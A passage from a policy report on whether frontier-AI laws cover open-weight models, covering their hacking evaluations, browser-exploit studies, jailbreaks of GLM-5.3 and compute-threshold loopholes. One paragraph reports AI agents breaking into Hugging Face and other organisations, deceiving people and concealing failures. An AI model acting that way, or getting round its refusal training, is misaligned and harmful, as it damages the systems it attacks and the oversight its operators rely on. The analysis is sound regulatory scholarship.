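AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on and couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The network also had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

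The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into an attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For this test, CAISI had the American models' outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

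Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and scored higher on ExploitBench, with 32% against 24% in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21%, so differences of a few points mean little.) K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

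One success in ten may be enough for an attacker, who can try again. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Such an attack is close to the conduct the state laws describe. It is much less clear that it could do $1 billion of damage, since a company that could lose that much should have better defences than the test network.

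### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox study

Zhipu AI, known as Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. A regulator watching for large new pre-training runs would have had no warning of this improvement.

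Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it competes with Z.ai and had restricted Mythos Preview over the same danger. But government testers at Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice the previous model's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

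The security firm Irregular was less impressed by GLM-5.3, which completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and not identical assessment. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, and the model had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that this left them unsure whether the model had really discovered the flaws. A high score on well-known older software may therefore overstate what a model can do to software it has never seen.

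Memorization is a harder explanation to support for Epoch AI's study of the Firefox browser, because the study used security fixes that were only weeks old. Browser makers often publish a fix in their public code before they send the update to users. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and access to the public changes made since. The model worked out which changes were security fixes and built attacks on the flaws they repaired. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A press account in Russian, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The attacks worked against every release between 17 September and 26 October.

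In each case the model also had to rediscover a flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to repeat the result on Chrome and failed, so the study does not show that GLM-5.3 can break into every browser. Reading a stranger's files is also not a catastrophe in the statutory sense. But a browser has many users, and an attacker with $1,000 and two days could have had a working attack on one before its users received the update.

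For GLM-5.3, there is good evidence of the conduct described in the state laws' definition, but only indirect evidence of the scale of harm. No laboratory can test for a billion dollars in real losses, so a legislature that waits for proof of scale probably won't get it until a disaster has happened.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Several groups have used different tests to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured the longest tasks a model can handle, based on how long they take humans.

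| Source of estimate | Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | About 4 months |
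| CAISI, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's and Barry's estimates of the same model's lag differ by two or three months, which gives a rough idea of how precise such estimates are. They also depend on release dates, so they leave out models that the leading companies use only internally. A lag in hacking may not apply to biology or other fields, as AISI warned about its own figure.

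The lag could grow if closed models improve suddenly. In July, AISI said it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on Anthropic's ExploitBench test.

### Safeguards after the weights are public

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch how people use the model, block dangerous requests with separate filters, ban customers and withdraw the model altogether. It cannot do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these controls permanently. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which someone with the weights can often undo.

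CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that this training can be incomplete even before anyone tampers with it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a criminal purpose. Refusing such requests is difficult because many security professionals do this work legitimately. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested.

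Chinese developers have made their models better at resisting simple tricks. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, while American models complied with 8% (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). GLM-5.2 did much better on CAISI's later test. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's own safeguarded models resisted the same techniques. The researchers also altered the weights of one copy of GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and Kumari reports that this copy could still do most of its normal work.

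Z.ai acted responsibly even though no state law binds it. It held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for extra safety testing and, according to Axios, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Once it had published the weights, however, it could do little about misuse. Criminals had already shown interest in the previous version, GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could make that model help them.

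### What is known about these models' compute

This matters for coverage only if the models are below the thresholds, and for most of them the public evidence is incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are very probably below the American threshold, though K3 is probably above the EU's. For GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the closest available figure is an estimate of the compute used for GLM-5's base training, which is about a fifteenth of the American threshold. If the later models share that base, their post-training would have had to use nearly fourteen times as much compute as the base training for them to reach the threshold. That is very unlikely, but an outsider cannot rule it out. Epoch AI's table gives no compute figure for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

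Epoch's table also has no training compute figures for the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so anyone who calls them "covered models" is inferring it from who made them. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold. It puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, below the threshold at 5.8 × 10^24. On Epoch's index of general ability, Grok 4 scores 147 and K2.5 scores 148, well within the margin of error. So an open-weight model matched one above the threshold about six months later, with perhaps a hundredth of the compute. xAI may have trained Grok 4 inefficiently, in which case the ratio overstates the underlying progress. Still, if both models were released in California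 today, only Grok 4's developer would have to publish a transparency report.

### Specialised biology models

The state laws cover only foundation models, which must be general by definition, so some models fall outside the laws however much compute their developers use. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences to generate more of them would probably not meet the definition, even if its developer used 10^27 operations. The developer might have to argue that the model isn't covered, because the genomes of thousands of species are in one sense a broad data set, and biologists can use such a model for many purposes. But the definition's phrase "general output" is hard to apply to a model that can produce only these sequences.

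The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leads to the same result. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but only if the model is general-purpose.

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, gave these models their own threshold of 10^23 operations. Lowering the state threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, or even to 10^23, would still leave them out. A legislature that wanted to cover them would have to change how the law defines the models it covers or write a separate rule.

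The state laws' omission of specialised models matters most when someone uses one together with a general model. Suppose someone plans the laboratory work with an assistant built on a frontier model and designs the sequence with a biology model. The frontier model's developer has to consider its model's contribution to the risk. The biology model's developer has no duty under the state laws, even though its model may have provided a capability that no chatbot has.

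The danger of either kind of model is harder to judge in biology than in hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading general models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That is worrying if open-weight models reach the same level a few months later, but these tests measure knowledge more than success in the lab. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were right.

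### The case for leaving these models out

The best-documented failures of control in 2026 happened at the largest developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The research group METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions, but found no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. If loss of control is the main concern, a law for a few large companies seems to cover the right developers.

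This is a strong argument about escape, but it depends partly on who keeps records. OpenAI and Anthropic run agents on a large scale, examine what the agents did and publish some of the results. Nobody does this systematically for people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, so a lack of reported incidents there is weak evidence that none have happened. We also can't learn much from the incidents about deliberate misuse, which is the more obvious danger from a model without working safeguards.

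Supporters of narrow coverage can also argue that a lag of several months is useful. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Anthropic had given trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A later open-weight model cannot exploit any flaw they repaired if the system has been updated. Open-weight models also help defenders, because a hospital or a small security firm can run one cheaply without sending its data to anyone.

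However, the head start helps only if repairs reach users, and in the Firefox study the published repairs led the model to the flaws. Defenders also had early access because Anthropic chose to give it, and none of the three state laws requires a developer to give such access.

In biology, the strongest evidence for restraint is a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. Novices with AI help did not do significantly better than those without it. This is better evidence about real-world danger than any written test, and it should make people cautious about claims that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a weapon-maker. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, and it did not test trained biologists. Its models are also more than a year old, which is longer than any lag in the table, so open-weight models have probably had time to overtake them.

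A few months is long enough for a software company to repair a flaw, which can take days, but legislation can take much longer. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. If lawmakers wait until an open-weight model has proved dangerous, several more generations of such models will be out before the rule takes effect. The rule could still govern the next release, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Any useful decision about an open-weight model therefore has to come before its release, when much of the evidence is in the developer's own tests. The state laws do not require developers to run those tests on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

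## Deciding whether a fine-tuned or distilled model counts

Developers often start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a modest amount of specialised data. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes very little computing power.

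All three raise the legal questions of whose compute to include in a model's total and which company counts as the developer. The total may pass a threshold even though no single company did enough of the training to count as the model's developer.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that modified it becomes a "provider", the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the EU market. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

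Many companies that modify a model won't know that figure. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (threshold 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (threshold 10^23).

| Original model | Training compute | One third of that | Substitute if the figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
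| A small general-purpose model | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| GLM-5 (base training only) | 6.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| A systemic-risk model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A much larger systemic-risk model | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The substitute threshold can be far lower than one-third of the base model's actual training compute. A company would have to train GLM-5 on another 9.5 trillion tokens to use a third of its base compute, but it would pass the substitute threshold after about 140 billion. The higher threshold applies to GLM-5 because Zhipu AI published the figures needed to estimate the model's compute. If a developer keeps its compute secret, the lower threshold applies to companies that modify its model.

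Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model uses far less compute than either threshold. For example, fine-tuning Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula. That is roughly one five-hundredth of the substitute threshold for a systemic-risk model. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently meet its test and called the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* adds that companies become providers by modifying a model "only in exceptional circumstances".

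A company that passes the test for an ordinary general-purpose model has limited duties. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified one is too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that another company that significantly changes such a model seems to come under the rules straight away, at least for the modified version. That company could therefore owe documentation two years before the original developer does.

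It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, so the customer supplies the data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, but it treats control of the weights as an important factor, which suggests the original developer would be responsible.

None of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) changes these rules. But the law firm gives two 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, so a company relying on the 2025 text should check for a newer version.

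### What a compute test misses

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model becomes. Weakening a model's refusals, as Anthropic's researchers did with a copy of GLM-5.3, can take a tiny fraction of the original training compute. The Commission's underlying condition, a significant change in systemic risk, could cover such a modification, but its FAQ ties provider status "specifically" to the one-third test. A company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute would therefore have a good argument that it was not a provider.

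The Commission considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications in its own risk assessment, which would explain why the Commission leaves them alone. That division of labour is sensible for a systemic-risk model, but the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to assess systemic risk.

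The way the Commission counts compute also leaves a gap. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute that trained them towards the new model's total. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro's total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 5 × 10^23. The modified model is above 10^25, but the company has used only about 5% of the original's compute, which is too little to make it a provider. DeepSeek did not do the extra training. Under the guidelines as worded, it is hard to identify anyone who must notify the Commission.

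Merging models produces the same result with less compute. The Commission adds together the compute used to create all the merged models, but averaging their weights takes almost none. In principle, a hobbyist could therefore take the total over the threshold in an afternoon without becoming a provider under the one-third test. If two merged models came from the same base model, the guidelines also leave unclear whether the base model's compute counts once or twice. Counting it once makes more sense, because the developer trained the base model only once.

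A company that trains a distilled model from scratch would normally be its provider under the ordinary definition, without relying on the one-third rule. But because the teacher's training compute isn't counted, the student is presumed to pose systemic risk only if its own training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Otherwise it would be classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it, however capable the teacher was.

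### Who has "trained" a model in the American states

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run and from later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says this definition is "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's, and Illinois also uses California's definitions. Uncertainty about how to apply the definition therefore probably exists in all three states.

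A developer that modifies its own model must clearly count the operations used for both the original training and the modification. If it used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model because the total exceeds 10^26. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations of its own to modify somebody else's open-weight model should also count as a frontier developer.

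The difficult case is a company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The modified model is still a frontier model because the total includes the original training run. Whether the company is a frontier developer depends on whether it has "trained" that model, and New York's law doesn't define "train" or the standalone term "developer".

Under one reading of the Act, the company would be a frontier developer. The Act counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same developer trained that model. Its definition of a frontier developer refers back to this way of counting, so the company could be treated as having trained a model with 2.01 × 10^26 operations.

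The narrower reading is stronger. A frontier developer is someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the company in this example used only 10^24 operations. Under the broad reading, a supermarket chain with $500 million in revenue could also become a large frontier developer because it had fine-tuned a covered model to answer customers' questions. It would then have to publish a safety framework and report to the state every quarter. Legislators repeatedly narrowed these laws, so they probably didn't want that result.

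But the text is unclear on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, but its list does not include companies that fine-tune those models. New York could perhaps clarify this by regulation, since the Act has a section on rulemaking. Until a state does so, a company that modifies a model using less than 10^26 operations of its own is probably outside these laws, but that isn't certain.

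The narrower reading also creates a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make it a frontier model. But neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so neither would have to publish a transparency report for it.

For now, few companies that modify downloaded models need to worry about this. The recent open-weight models with usable compute estimates are well below 10^26, so modest fine-tuning can't take them over that threshold on any reading. The question could arise sooner for customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the state laws don't specify whether control of the weights matters. Even on the broad reading, the civil penalties would apply only to modifiers with revenue above $500 million.

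The original developer retains some responsibility in New York. The Act counts making a frontier model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm from deployment. A large frontier developer that publishes a model's weights so has good reason to assess what others could turn the model into. The Act doesn't give the original developer this reason if it was below the threshold.

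### New York's deleted distillation clause

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted some distilled models as frontier models. According to the New York State Senate's bill text, a model qualified if it exceeded the bill's main compute and cost thresholds, or if it was produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model and cost more than $5 million in compute. An earlier Senate print of the bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

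The drafters may have aimed the clause at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, but the evidence is circumstantial. The timing fits, DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of R1's base model at about $5.6 million, just above the clause's minimum, and OpenAI had accused the company of distilling OpenAI models.

The clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek's R1 anyway. It required the teacher model to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that no model passed that threshold until Grok 3, which came out a month after R1. DeepSeek also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which the definition did not cover.

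The bill's $100 million spending test for companies, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, was a bigger obstacle to coverage. A company whose only covered model was a distilled model that cost $6 million would have had no duties under the bill. It would have needed about 17 such models to reach the threshold.

The clause would have worked much better on companies that were already large. A leading developer often distils its biggest model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and most customers may use the smaller model. Under the 2025 text, that model would have been a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, it is one only if its own training exceeded 10^26 operations.

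The 2026 amendment removed the clause, most likely because New York was adopting California's definition, which had no equivalent. The clause would also have been hard to apply. A company that buys answers through another developer's online service usually can't tell whether the model that produced them was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the state laws don't require anyone to publish that figure.

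The legislature deleted an explicit rule on distillation, which may also affect how courts read the current text. A court would have reason to reject the argument that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher and that the student therefore inherits the teacher's compute.

### Two other ways to cover derived models

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, specified when a fine-tuned model would count as a new one, which SB 53 leaves open. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the modified version would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against critical harms the derivative might cause.

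SB 1047's limit was close to a third of the American threshold, but it was fixed, whereas the EU test depends on the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier would have reached SB 1047's limit with less than a fifth of the compute needed to meet the EU's one-third test. SB 1047's limit was also easier to apply, because a modifier needed to know only its own compute and costs and whether the original was covered. However, the bill left open-weight developers responsible for derivatives they could neither see nor withdraw.

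The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) has no special rule for fine-tuning or distillation. It would apply to a company that has developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of compute and has used at least $100 million of compute on one or more foundation models in the past 12 months. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 50% utilisation, these amounts would buy about 4.5 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^25 operations.

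Once a company passes both tests, its safety protocol must cover its foundation models generally and explain how it excludes those that pose limited risk. The protocol therefore covers a distilled model without anyone having to prove how the company made it. When the company tests a model, it must also consider whether others could modify it or use it "to create another foundation model". But a small company that only distils or fine-tunes would stay outside the bill, as it would have under New York's 2025 text. The bill was in a House committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668*.

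### Whether to name a technique

Critics of a clause like New York's can argue that a law naming one technique will soon be out of date, and the earlier print's definition supports them. It required a larger teacher and a smaller student, so it would not have covered a student of equal size. It required supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers, so a developer could have avoided it by having the teacher grade the student's attempts instead. It also required "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it might not have covered a student that became much better than its teacher.

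The definition could also have been too broad. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer that trains on public web pages will use some of it without meaning to distil anything. The Commission leaves publicly accessible synthetic data out of its compute count because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A rule on distillation would need a similar exception, or at least would need to cover only developers that deliberately used the teacher's outputs.

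These are good objections to the definition, but a broader clause could avoid most of them by covering any model whose developer deliberately used another model's weights or outputs to obtain much of its capability, whatever the training method. That clause would take longer to become outdated, but it would cause more arguments about what "much" means. Michigan's approach avoids those arguments for the largest spenders because it covers them whatever technique they use. Changing the definition of distillation would do little about a small company that cheaply copies a dangerous capability unless the law also changed its test for which companies it binds.

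## Accounting for computing and tools added after training

Fine-tuning, distillation and merging produce new weights. But a model can become more capable while its weights stay the same, if whoever runs it gives it more time to reason, more attempts or better tools. Inference compute is the computing that a trained model uses when it answers or acts. None of the four frontier AI laws counts it towards a threshold unless the output is used for training.

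### How a finished model gains ability

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token takes another pass through its parameters. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which shows that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose with the computing it used on each problem.

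Another method is to run the model many times and keep the best result. If it solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, because its chance of failing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success rises to 90% with 22 tries and 99% with 44.

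Running a model many times only helps if someone can tell which try succeeded. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares a perfect checker with majority voting, which picks the most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, voting makes a model less accurate if it is usually wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time, the correct answer would win a ten-try vote less than once in a thousand times.

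The tries also have to be independent. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate across many tasks because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. Ten tries at each task would still leave its success rate at 10%.

Repeated attempts work well in hacking because the attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which resembles the example above, but one success gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. Defenders of a real network may also respond to the first failure and make later attempts harder. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, so testing a hundred candidate answers could take months.

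A third method is to run the model in an agent loop. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, prompts the model for a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, then saves the result and returns it to the model to choose the next step. Tools can also check the model's work, for example by running a program it wrote to see whether it crashes. GLM-5.3 presumably worked in a loop like this on its Firefox attacks. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that an agent's capability depends as much on the scaffolding as on the model.

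### How much training this can replace

By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fivefold. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would therefore be equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training compute. The earlier studies he cites suggest a range of 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude for each tenfold increase in inference.

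The table applies this rule to four open-weight models. It shows how much more inference each would need to perform like a similar model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Extra inference at 0.7 | Range from 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 28 times | 10 to 110 times |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 47 times | 15 to 220 times |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 150 times | 33 to 1,100 times |
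| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 190 times | 40 to 1,600 times |

These figures are only illustrations. The rule comes from work on older models. Some recent models already reason at length in ordinary use, so they may have less left to gain.

The gains also depend on the task. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually replace about 99% of a model's training compute, and that performance then levels off. The gains continue beyond that point in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can replace 99.9% or more.

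A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would use more inference to stay below a threshold, because every customer's request would cost more. Ord adds that open-weight models are less dangerous if users need vast amounts of computing to get the best performance from them.

The cost is less of an obstacle for an attacker with a single valuable target. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that a full-length run of its network attack cost just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 28 times as much computing would cost about $30.

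### What the legal totals count

Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to the computation used for a model's "training". A recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act), quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, says this covers activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Act's computation threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators interpret "training" very broadly.

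The computing totals in the state laws include computing used for "material modifications" as well as the original training. A regulator could argue that scaffolding is a material modification, but the developer would reply that it leaves the foundation model unchanged. Even if the regulator won, the total might include only the computing used to make the modification, and writing an agent loop takes almost none.

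Ansari describes the EU Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the British approach as "silent" on inference. His comparison omits the state laws, but their wording leads to the same result.

California's vetoed SB 1047 did address scaffolding. As Pistillo and Villalobos note, its definition of a covered model derivative included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". However, the original model had to be above the threshold.

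In the EU, whether inference counts as training compute depends on how its output is used. If a developer has a model reason at length about a million problems and then trains a model on the best answers, the Commission counts all of that reasoning, provided the answers aren't public. It counts none of the reasoning when customers have the model work on the same problems.

The computing used for a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning should also count under the Commission's general rule, because those attempts contribute to the model's abilities. The state laws explicitly mention reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so a developer could argue for leaving out the computing used to generate that data.

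If a developer trains on some samples from a batch of synthetic data, it must count the computing used to generate the whole batch, including the samples it discarded. It can leave out the computing used in a failed experiment in generating synthetic data if it discards all the results.

Customers' conversations are harder to classify. If a developer trains on them, it is using private text that its own model partly wrote. Read literally, the guidelines would require the developer to count the computing that produced the model's replies, though the Commission may not have had this case in mind.

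Training after a model's release counts toward the total. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the provider to keep monitoring the total. A model could therefore cross the threshold months after it went on sale, but only through more training, because giving customers ten times as much reasoning per question would not change the total.

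Developers can also use inference to improve the next version of a model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play the board game Go, ran its network thousands of times to search for a good move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search directly, and repeated the process. Ord suggests that language-model developers could do something similar. The EU would count the computing used for this search, so a developer just below the threshold has some reason to let its customers run the extra reasoning instead.

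### Putting inference into the threshold

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a score that combines both kinds of computing:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call it "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and do not specify values for the weights a and b. Setting a to 1 and b to 0.7 gives a score consistent with Ord's rule.

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 50 billion active parameters. The model performs about 10^11 operations to produce each token, so a 1,000-token reply takes 10^14. An agent that writes 100 million tokens during a long project takes 10^19.

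| Use of the same model | Training term | Inference term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short reply | 25 | 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 | 34.8 |
| A long agent project | 25 | 0.7 × 19 = 13.3 | 38.3 |

The difference of 3.5 is equivalent to training the model with about 3,000 times as much compute, so whether the law covered the model would depend largely on who was using it. The developer doesn't know who will use the model when it releases it, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. Ord objects that including inference in the threshold would shift the law from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses. Such a threshold would also fail the California Legislature's requirement that people should be able to determine beforehand whether the law covers them.

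If a regulator scored every model at the same standard amount of inference, the score would rank models exactly as training compute does, because the inference term would be the same for all of them. The regulator could instead use the point where more inference stops helping each model. This would add information, but finding the point requires testing the model, and a regulator with good test results would have less need for the score.

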